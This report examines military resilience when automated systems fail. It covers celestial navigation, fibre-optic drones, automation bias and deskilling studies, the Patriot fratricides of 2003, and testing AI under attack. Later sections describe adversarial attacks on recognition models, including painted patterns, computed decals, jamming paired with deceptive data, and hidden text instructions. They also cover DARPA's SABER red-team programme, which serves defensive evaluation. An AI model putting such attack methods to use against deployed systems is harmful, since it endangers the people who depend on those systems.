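sideways error = distance sailed × tan(steering error).

At 16 knots, a ship covers 192 nautical miles in 12 hours, so steering one degree off course puts it about 3.4 nautical miles to one side of its intended track. That error is harmless in mid-ocean but could wreck a ship in a strait.

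The result shows what a prepared crew can do. The Essex's sailors had trained before deployment and, on two earlier ocean crossings, kept practice plots that they could check against GPS. Most ships probably couldn't have done as well. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the Navy's navigator course whether they had ever completed the daily celestial exercise their ships require, and fewer than half said yes. The Navy has since lengthened that course from five weeks to seven and made celestial practice compulsory on ocean crossings, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*.

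Celestial navigation depends on an accurate clock. The Earth turns by one nautical mile at the equator every four seconds, so a clock that is wrong by a minute puts the calculated position there 15 nautical miles too far east or west. A clock set from a spoofed GPS signal would carry its error into the star fix, so the ship needs a separate clock that is regularly checked against other sources.

### Drones on a glass fibre

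Fibre-optic drones replace only the radio link, the part of a modern drone system that an enemy attacks most. Both sides in Ukraine have used them since 2024. The drone carries a reel of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it and transmits the pilot's commands and the camera's video as light. Radio jamming therefore can't break the control link, and detectors that rely on a drone's radio signals can't find it. Some anti-tank missiles of the 1950s already trailed control wires.

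The fibre's weight leaves the drone less capacity for explosives or batteries. Ordinary coated fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, not counting the reel. The table assumes a drone that can lift three kilograms.

| Length of fibre | Weight of fibre | Left for the reel and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.7 kg | 2.3 kg |
| 20 km | 1.4 kg | 1.6 kg |
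| 40 km | 2.8 kg | 0.2 kg |

A bigger drone can carry more but is more expensive and easier to see. The length of the fibre limits the total distance the drone can fly, including detours. Branches, vehicles or sharp turns can snap the fibre, which ends the flight if the drone has no other control link. Fibre left on the ground may also help the enemy trace the launch site.

Fibre drones remove the dependence on a radio link very effectively, but they still need electronics, a camera and a trained pilot, so a faulty batch of controllers would ground them just as it would ground radio drones. A force with both kinds can use radio drones where jamming is weak and save the fibre drones for places where it is strong.

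### Simple navigation and communication compared

No simple method is best at everything. The values for celestial navigation in the next table come from the Essex, and the rest are rough typical values.

| Navigation method | Accuracy | Delay | Exposure to detection | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map and compass | About 100 m after walking 2 km on a bearing | Minutes | None from the equipment | Days |
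| Celestial fix | About 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) | Up to 15 hours or more between fixes | None from the equipment | Weeks, then regular practice |
| Ground radio navigation | Tens to hundreds of metres | Seconds | None for the user, but the transmitters are easy to find | Hours |

The figure for map and compass assumes a three-degree error, which puts a soldier 105 metres off course after two kilometres. The soldier can correct this at a recognisable road or hilltop, but in a featureless desert the error keeps growing.

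Ground radio navigation uses powerful transmitters on land. Their signals are much stronger than satellite signals and therefore harder to jam. It is the only method in the table that could guide a ship through a narrow channel in fog. But it works only within range of the transmitters, which are large and can't move, so an enemy might end service across a whole region with a few missiles.

A celestial fix with an error of 3.7 kilometres can get a ship across an ocean but is too inaccurate for aiming artillery. The quantum sensors in recent trials were generally more accurate, but few ships will carry them soon.

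Communication fallbacks differ more in speed and exposure:

| Communication method | Capacity | Delay | Exposure to detection | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field telephone | One conversation per line | None after someone has laid the wire | No radio signal, but an enemy can tap or follow the wire | Hours |
| Shortwave radio | Voice, or roughly 2,400 bits a second | Seconds, if conditions allow | High, because the signal carries for hundreds of kilometres | Weeks |
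| Courier | A memory card or a bag of papers | Travel time | Visible on the road, but no radio signal | Little, apart from knowing the route |

Couriers can carry a lot of data. One who takes an hour to deliver a 64-gigabyte card moves an average of 142 million bits a second, about 59,000 times the rate of the shortwave radio. The card could hold a week's satellite pictures. But a warning of an air raid would arrive an hour late, so a headquarters might send the warning by radio and the pictures by motorcycle.

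Field telephones suit a command post that stays in one place for days. They are much less useful to a unit that moves every few hours, because its soldiers would spend much of that time laying and collecting wire. With any method, the recipient still has to check who sent the message, for example with keys delivered by hand.

### Choosing the essential tenth

A manual process can't keep up with an automated one, so someone has to decide what to leave undone. If the targeting software failed during a campaign as busy as the one against Iran, with about 340 targets a day, and the staff could handle a tenth of them, or 34, about 306 would be left each day.

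Waiting until the failure to choose the 34 most important targets would leave too little time to complete them. Assume that 20 people work 12 hours each, giving 240 hours a day, and that a target takes seven hours by hand. That is enough time for 34 targets. If they first spend half an hour ranking each of the 340 candidates, they use 170 hours, and the remaining 70 are enough for only ten targets.

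| Method of choosing | Hours spent choosing | Targets completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all 340 after the failure | 170 | 10 |
| Apply a rule agreed beforehand | Almost none | 34 |
| Take targets in order of arrival | None | 34, mostly less important |

Taking targets as they arrive would waste most of the capacity. If 20 of the 340 were missile launchers about to fire, the staff would handle only two of them on average. If they put launchers first, they could handle all 20 and 14 other targets.

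The commander therefore has to write the rule before the failure, in terms that tired staff can apply without a computer. It might put weapons firing at friendly troops first, then launchers seen within the past hour, and postpone all fixed buildings, which can usually wait. The rule will need to change as the campaign progresses, since air-defence radars may be essential targets on the first day and hardly matter a month later.

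A tenth of the targets may represent much more than a tenth of the military value. If the 34 chosen targets account for half the value of all 340, the fallback preserves half the total value during the failure. This estimate depends on the commander judging value correctly. An enemy who learns the rule can also put out dummy launchers, each of which would take up seven hours of staff time.

If the software returned after three days, 918 targets would be left over, many with outdated locations. Staff should make the system treat these as new reports that need checking, instead of resuming where it stopped.

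### Objections to old methods

The most obvious problem with manual fallbacks is speed. Air defence is too fast for maps and telephones, so its fallback has to be a simpler automatic system with its own sensor and power. Manual methods suit tasks where the delay they add is small compared with the time available, such as crossing an ocean or planning a strike on a bridge. They may also be the quickest option. In Ukraine, driving to a substation to operate it by hand was slower than remote control but much faster than replacing the damaged electronics.

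Keeping two ways of working takes time and money. A headquarters that practises manual procedures one day a month spends about 5% of its working days on them, and it also has to replace maps, batteries and wire. Practising only the essential tasks would reduce this burden. So would using old methods to check new ones, as a ship's navigator does by comparing a star fix with GPS. The check may reveal a spoofed position, so the time is useful even if the electronics never fail. For rarely needed equipment that takes months to learn, a second digital system may still be cheaper.

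Low-technology methods are vulnerable too. An enemy can cut a telephone wire, ambush a courier, forge a paper order or locate a shortwave radio. Most of these attacks require someone to be nearby, and disabling 50 telephone lines usually takes 50 cuts, whereas one piece of malware can reach 50 substations in minutes. That advantage disappears if all the wires run through one switchboard or every courier uses the same bridge, because the enemy then needs only one attack.

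## Keeping people able to work without the system

A paper chart or a hand-operated switch is useless if nobody on duty can work with it. People lose this ability in several ways. They may trust the machine so much that they don't notice when it is wrong. Their skills may fade without practice. Someone who has only been watching a system may not understand the situation well enough to take over suddenly. These problems need different remedies, because even a well-practised navigator may believe a false position on the screen.

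### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject machine advice that deserves trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

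People who knew least about AI changed their answer after seeing its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But few participants were near the top of the AI knowledge scale, and the rate includes switches to both right and wrong answers. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

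Some military evidence now comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Among rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

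West Point's training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice. No lives depended on either group's answers.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which is probably too high. That figure is meant to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the study counts 1,592 such rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which participants would have received any AI advice at all (702 people with five easier rounds each, and advice in 45% of those rounds, gives about 1,580). The figure therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and sensibly kept their answer.

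Operators who trust a system too little can also cause deaths. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the system's output.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Their manual flying skills had held up well. Only two ever practised without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, but when all 16 flew that way during arrival, they left their course on one of 48 occasions.

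They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next.

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading was false | 15 of 16 |

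The pilots almost always noticed when an instrument behaved oddly, but didn't always check it against another. When an altimeter lagged, five pilots didn't look at the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude.

The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand with only the basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. With 16 pilots and no comparison group that had always flown by hand, the study can't show how much skill they had lost to automation. But its pattern matches that of a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept their hand skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight.

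If targeting staff forget in the same way, they will probably still be able to plot a position on a paper map after a year of using the software, but they are more likely to lose the habit of asking whether a report is out of date or contradicts another.

### Finding polyps without AI

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken a skill comes from medicine. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the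 three months after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study with no group of doctors who never used AI, so some other change over those months may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, though more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. A wider review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

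A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), then found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a smaller version of the Polish effect.

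The timing also differed, as the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI for a while. But the Polish case is more relevant to a force whose software fails suddenly, because its staff will have been using the system until then.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Operators were at the controls both times, but they could not easily correct the system's errors.

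In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. On 23 March 2003, the system classified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. About a week later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile flew towards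 the false target, homed in on a US Navy F-18 there and destroyed it.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. The Army nevertheless cut training after the 1991 Gulf War and put less experienced people at the controls. It drilled crews in fixed procedures and taught them to trust the system. Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such systems reliably.

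In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor developed the software. Exercises had already shown that Patriot identified friendly aircraft poorly, but operators tried the system so late in development that fixing this was difficult and expensive. In Ding's view, even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the system.

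Ding's explanation fits the Tornado better, because even a good crew would have had only a minute to decide, based on a wrong identification. Training might well have saved the F-18, since the officer needed to know what his own order would do. A design with separate commands for preparing a launcher and allowing it to fire could also have saved it.

### Practice and surprise outages

The obvious remedy for fading skills is to work without the system regularly. Casner and colleagues recommend practising navigation and fault-finding more often than manual control. Since such skills can fade within four months, one large exercise a year is probably not enough.

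What people practise matters as much as how often. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the simulator's failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered only a few familiar faults. Similarly, Hawley reports that in later tests, Patriot crews still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

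Staff should not know in advance when an outage exercise will happen or what type of failure it will involve. A blank screen is an easy test because everyone notices it. In a harder exercise, the map keeps updating although one data source stopped six hours ago, or the software gives a plausible but wrong position. Organisers can record how long staff take to notice the fault, what they check first and how much essential work they finish.

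Organisers can also plant known errors in ordinary work. Software at some airports does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A targeting cell could mix records with known faults into its training queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The cell would need about 100 planted errors to measure the catch rate to within ten percentage points. Nobody should plant them in a live target list, where a missed one could lead to a strike.

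### Displays and handovers

A display that shows how sure the system is may help people decide when to trust it. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Trained people may therefore use information about reliability that others ignore. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment doesn't show that such labels improve decisions.

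Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs make people check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a building on a target list, the date and latest photograph may be more useful than "87% confident". A confidence score calculated from the outdated records for the school in Minab might have been high.

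The Vincennes case shows how much the way a system displays basic facts matters. Several of the crew reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Ding describes one explanation, that they mistook its decreasing distance from the ship for decreasing altitude. An arrow marked "climbing" would have been harder to misread. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that interface design affects even highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends keeping designs consistent when a system is upgraded.

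A staged handover gives people time to rebuild their picture of the situation before they take full control. For example, an air-defence operator might first name the three most urgent tracks, then take over identification while the software keeps following the aircraft, and finally take charge of firing. There is little direct evidence that this works, and a partial handover can cause its own errors. When the 747 pilots abandoned a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while steering by hand with some automation still on, but only 2 of 32 with less automation. Keeping the launchers on standby in Iraq was also a kind of staged control, and one officer misunderstood what the next stage would do. Each stage needs a clear name, and the operator should say aloud what the machine can still do on its own.

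### Orders for units that are cut off

Even a skilled unit will stop working if it has to wait for permission that can't arrive. Many armies therefore use mission command, in which commanders set the purpose and limits of an order and let subordinates choose the method. For example, headquarters might order a unit to keep supplies from crossing a river until Friday without firing on the village. If the main bridge collapses and the radio fails, the local commander can move to the next crossing without asking.

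Patriot shows the danger of withholding authority instead. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Luckily, no more missiles came. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had been permitted to fire in self-defence, so delegating authority can also lead to fatal mistakes. As with paper orders, a commander can limit the damage by letting a cut-off unit strike only targets that headquarters has already approved, while leaving it free to move and defend itself.

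The best-known argument for simple communications and delegated command comes from Millennium Challenge 2002, a disputed US war game that cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people in live exercises and computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the "Red" side, a fictional opponent in the Persian Gulf. The US side, "Blue", disabled Red's main communication lines and expected it to switch to phones that Blue could intercept. Van Riper instead sent messages by motorcycle courier, used light signals to launch aircraft and let subordinates act on general instructions. Red attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 US ships in the simulation.

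The organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise. Van Riper complained that they made him expose his air-defence radars to attack and stopped him from firing at aircraft bringing in US troops. He gave up command of Red and said the exercise had become scripted to let Blue win. The organisers later acknowledged in their report that the limits on Red had eventually led to a scripted ending.

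Defenders of the exercise reply that it was meant to test new methods and train thousands of troops, who would have had nothing to do for nearly two weeks if the game had ended with the first attack. Some also argue that the simulation put the fleet unrealistically close to shore and modelled its defences poorly.

The restart was reasonable for training, but it made Blue's later victory weak evidence that the new methods worked. The 16 sunk ships also do not show that a real fleet would have lost. The couriers are more convincing, but they suited Red partly because it chose when to attack and could send its messages early, while Blue had to react within minutes.

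### The cost in training hours

This practice takes people away from other work. The Maven targeting system has more than 100,000 users. If each spent one eight-hour day every three months working without it, the practice would take 3.2 million hours a year, the working time of about 1,800 full-time staff.

Most users don't need that much training. If a tenth of them could do the essential work during an outage, training only them would take 320,000 hours, equivalent to about 180 full-time staff. But some of those trained will be on leave, ill or in another job when the system fails. A unit that needs ten trained people at any moment and expects only half to be available has to train 20.

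Shorter, more frequent sessions may also make better use of training time. Eight half-days a year take the same time as four full days, but leave about six weeks between sessions instead of three months. The pilot study suggests that ordinary computer-based simulators can maintain thinking skills, so much of the practice may not need expensive equipment. Hawley warns, though, that simulators have trouble preparing people for the extreme situations in which they are most needed.

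### When no person is fast enough

Some tasks leave no time for a person to take over. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that people can't directly control the interception of a ballistic missile, and that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. More training would not change this. If the automatic system and its automatic backup both fail, the people and equipment under attack can be protected only by shelter and dispersal.

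The rules for automatic fire also have to suit where the crew is working. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and worked much less well in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. A crew therefore needs to know which aircraft are due to pass, what kinds of false track its radar produces and how to switch automatic fire off. Ding reports that Patriot radars close to each other could create false missile tracks when tracking the same aircraft. A crew that knew this could insist on confirmation from a distant radar before allowing automatic fire, at the risk of losing a few seconds against a real missile.

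## Testing and repairing systems while an adversary adapts

A crew that knows every kind of false track its radar has produced will still see new kinds, because the enemy keeps changing its methods. The defender has to notice each new attack, find its cause and repair the system, preferably before the enemy changes methods again. Testing can find weaknesses before the enemy does, but it takes time, and the Pentagon's leaders want new AI models in use within 30 days of their release.

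### From attack to repair

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues describe the defender's response as a loop that restarts with every new attack, and they estimate how long each part takes.

| Step | What happens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and diagnose the attack | Staff or software find the errors and their cause | Highly variable |
| Develop a response | Engineers write a patch, or planners change tactics | Days to weeks |
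| Deploy software | The patched model replaces the old one | Hours |
| Retrain people | Crews learn the new tactics | Weeks |

The first step varies so much because it depends on luck and on how often staff make spot checks, unless software raises a statistical alarm.

The study compares this loop with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radios and radars. A side gained an advantage by quickly recognising when the enemy had defeated one of its devices, withdrawing it and issuing a new one. Britain had metal-coated strips that could fill German radar screens with false echoes, but it held them back for more than a year, partly for fear that Germany would copy them, and first dropped them over Hamburg in July 1943. A modern enemy may also save its best attack for a decisive day, so a year without a serious attack doesn't prove that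 a system is secure.

The comparison is too optimistic in one way, because German radar operators could see their screens fill up, but when a recognition model misses a tank, the screen looks normal.

### Why faster patching may not help

Suppose an enemy paints its vehicles in a pattern that a recognition model misses. One in 2,000 of the images in which the software finds nothing now contains such a vehicle. If staff recheck 50 of those images a day, they will take an average of

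2,000 / 50 = 40 days

to see the first one.

| Case | Notice | Develop fix | Deploy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 images checked a day | 40 days | 10 days | 1 day | 51 days |
| The same, with a faster fix | 40 days | 1 day | 1 day | 42 days |
| 500 images checked a day | 4 days | 10 days | 1 day | 15 days |

Writing the patch ten times faster shortens the exposure by 18%, while checking ten times as many images shortens it by 71%. Checking 500 images a day takes about four hours at half a minute each. If the enemy repaints its vehicles every 30 days, the first two defenders will usually finish a fix after the pattern has gone out of use, and the third will be exposed about half the time.

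Four days is a best case, because one missed vehicle doesn't prove an attack. Suppose the model already missed vehicles in one of every 2,000 such images, so the attack only doubles the rate. Over 30 days of checking 500 images a day, staff would find an average of 7.5 missed vehicles without an attack and 15 with one. An alarm set at 13 would go off by chance in about 4% of months without an attack, and would miss the attack about a quarter of the time. Staff may detect an attack sooner by looking at the images of missed vehicles than by counting them, since the same garish pattern on three trucks is hard to explain without an attack. Zhang and colleagues recommend having staff who watch for such patterns of failure.

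They also argue that an enemy can use an attack only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. This argument is most convincing when the attack is hard to change. An enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the defender spots each version within days. The argument is much less convincing for instructions hidden in text, which an enemy can reword in seconds.

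### DARPA's SABER programme

The RAND team could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples. DARPA has similar doubts about how far laboratory results apply in battle. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers in most demonstrations had complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

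The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team to play the enemy and attack complete vehicles instead of isolated models. The team will combine physical changes to the scene, computed attacks on AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight places to attack, from the scenes that supply training pictures to the data feed of the finished model.

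The drone exercise shows why jamming and deception need to be tested together. Jamming can cut the link to the human operator and leave the drone's own software in control, and the red team can then feed that software misleading data. Autonomy is supposed to be the drone's fallback against jamming, but testing either attack alone would not show that this fallback can be misled when the drone depends on it.

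| | Ground vehicle | Helicopter-type drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Several, including cameras, GPS, lidar and radar | Camera, possibly with thermal imaging |
| Task | Cross rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Performance measure | Average speed without a driver | Share of missions completed |

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a 24-month programme that begins with four months of planning and ends with a review of the lessons. Each vehicle gets a nine-month series of exercises, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine.

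DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team's access will range from full knowledge of the system to almost none. This should show how much secrecy protects a real vehicle, an effect RAND could test only on a small network. But the exercises exclude large language models, so they will reveal little about the one in the Maven targeting system.

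DARPA has awarded at least two contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the schedule started with Kitware's contract, the ground exercises began around September 2026 and the drone exercises will follow in mid-2027.

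No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, and many may never be, because the work is classified up to Secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. DARPA chose systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, so some may enter service before the programme ends.

### How SABER keeps score

Bastian's slides rate the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C).

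P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the three weights add up to one. DARPA's goal is for the score in the last experiment of each series to be 40% higher than in the first.

Suppose an attack slows the ground vehicle from 30 to 18 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, the score is 1.88. If the team then halves its time and cost, the score rises 45% to 2.73, even though the vehicle still drives at 18 kilometres an hour. A commander who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is should therefore ask for P alone.

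For the drone, the slides define performance under attack as the mission failure rate. Taken literally, that would lower the red team's score whenever an attack worked, so DARPA presumably means the mission success rate.

### What a useful test measures

Accuracy is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly. If only 1% of the pictures contain a launcher, a model that never marks one is still 99% accurate. Low accuracy can also mislead, because a vehicle whose camera model fails may still avoid every ditch using its lidar. The test therefore has to measure whether the mission succeeds, both with and without the attack.

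It also needs a control, such as the ordinary cargo marking that researchers compared with a computed decal. The figures below are for an invented test in which a drone flies 20 missions under each condition.

| Condition | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 18 of 20 |
| Plain panels in the scene | 14 of 20 |
| Computed patterns on the same panels | 8 of 20 |
| Computed patterns, with an operator taking over | 13 of 20 |

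The attack seems to cause ten lost missions, but plain panels alone cause four, so the computed patterns account for only six. The operator recovers five. Without the last row, a buyer could not tell whether to spend on a better model or on more operators.

Twenty missions per condition are too few to be sure that the patterns have an effect of their own. If they had none, a gap of six or more missions between the second and third rows would still appear about 11% of the time. With 40 missions per condition and the same proportions, that chance falls to about 1%. Each SABER experiment lasts at least seven days, and at ten runs a day, a week allows only about 17 runs under each of four conditions.

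Testers should not announce when the attack will begin. The test should continue after the attack succeeds, because testers need to record when the crew notices the problem, when it switches to the fallback and when the main system works normally again. After engineers repair the model, the red team should try a changed version of the attack, since the patch may stop only the original.

SABER compares performance with and without an attack, and will vary how easy the attacks are to detect. But its score doesn't include recovery time or the performance of a fallback, and improving the defences is outside its scope. The red team gets four rounds to improve its attacks on each vehicle. DARPA will give the vehicle's developers feedback, but plans no back-and-forth between them and the red team. The exercises will therefore show how quickly attackers learn, but not how quickly defenders do.

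### The argument over 30 days

On 9 January, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued a strategy that orders its AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Meeting this deadline is a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy lists testing among the possible "blockers".

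Officials argue that delay is also dangerous. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An old model may be less capable and keep flaws that its maker has since fixed. Frequent replacement also makes a stolen copy less useful to an enemy. A force that can install a new model in 30 days can probably install a repaired one quickly, especially if its systems have interchangeable parts, as the strategy demands.

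Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but object that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys, and that authorising more AI suppliers made this shortage worse. Language models change constantly, so one test before deployment is no longer enough. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that operators will avoid a model if nobody has identified how it fails, which would defeat the purpose of deploying it quickly. They report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

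Kane and Chaudhry are less accurate about the presidential memorandum of 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for new models "without delay", and the 30-day limit they attribute to it comes from the January strategy. They also write that it names no office responsible for making AI reliable, but it gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to draft a joint assurance strategy and standard testing methods. White House officials review the drafts, and the testing methods may stay classified. Kane and Chaudhry are right that the memorandum provides no money for this work.

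Suppose 100 targets appear each day. The old model misses 10 of them. The new one normally misses 6, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would make it miss 40. Another 30 days of testing would find and fix the fault.

| Choice | Extra targets missed, on average |
|---|---|
| Test for 30 more days | 30 × 4 = 120 |
| Deploy now, repair any fault after 51 days | 10% × 34 × 51 = 173 |
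| Deploy now, repair any fault after 15 days | 10% × 34 × 15 = 51 |

Deploying at once is better only if the force can find and repair a fault within about 35 days. Speed therefore makes most sense for a force that already checks its models closely, and spending money on spot checks supports both sides' aims. However, the calculation treats all errors as equal, when a bad summary of a supply report is easy to correct and a strike on a school is not. The 30-day rule could apply in full to office work, while a new targeting model could run alongside the old one until evaluators finish.

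The strategy may also discourage practice with fallbacks, because it requires a funding review of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI. Organisers could probably satisfy this rule and still practise fallbacks by starting an exercise with AI and switching it off halfway through.

### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, has lost much of its capacity while deployment has sped up. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, saying the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to Navy CRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

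GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery since then.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts listed by team | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in the cyber assessment team | 10 | 5 | 9 |

A letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) gives the starting figure as 126, so GAO's breakdown may leave out some posts.

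The office also shortened its list of weapons programmes to oversee, from 265 to 173. By GAO's figures, there were about three programmes per post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. This ratio understates the loss, because the reorganisation also ended the office's contractor support. For about two months, staff lacked access to the central test data that the contractor managed. Breaking Defense reports that some staff now oversee types of weapon in which they have no expertise. But GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

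Oversight is thinnest for the weapons being developed fastest. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's accelerated acquisition routes, according to Military Times. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's separate responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by then. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counted 378 reported uses of AI across the department in the same month. The individual services do most of the responsible-AI work themselves, so the three staff did not have to review all 378 uses, but they had little time to help.

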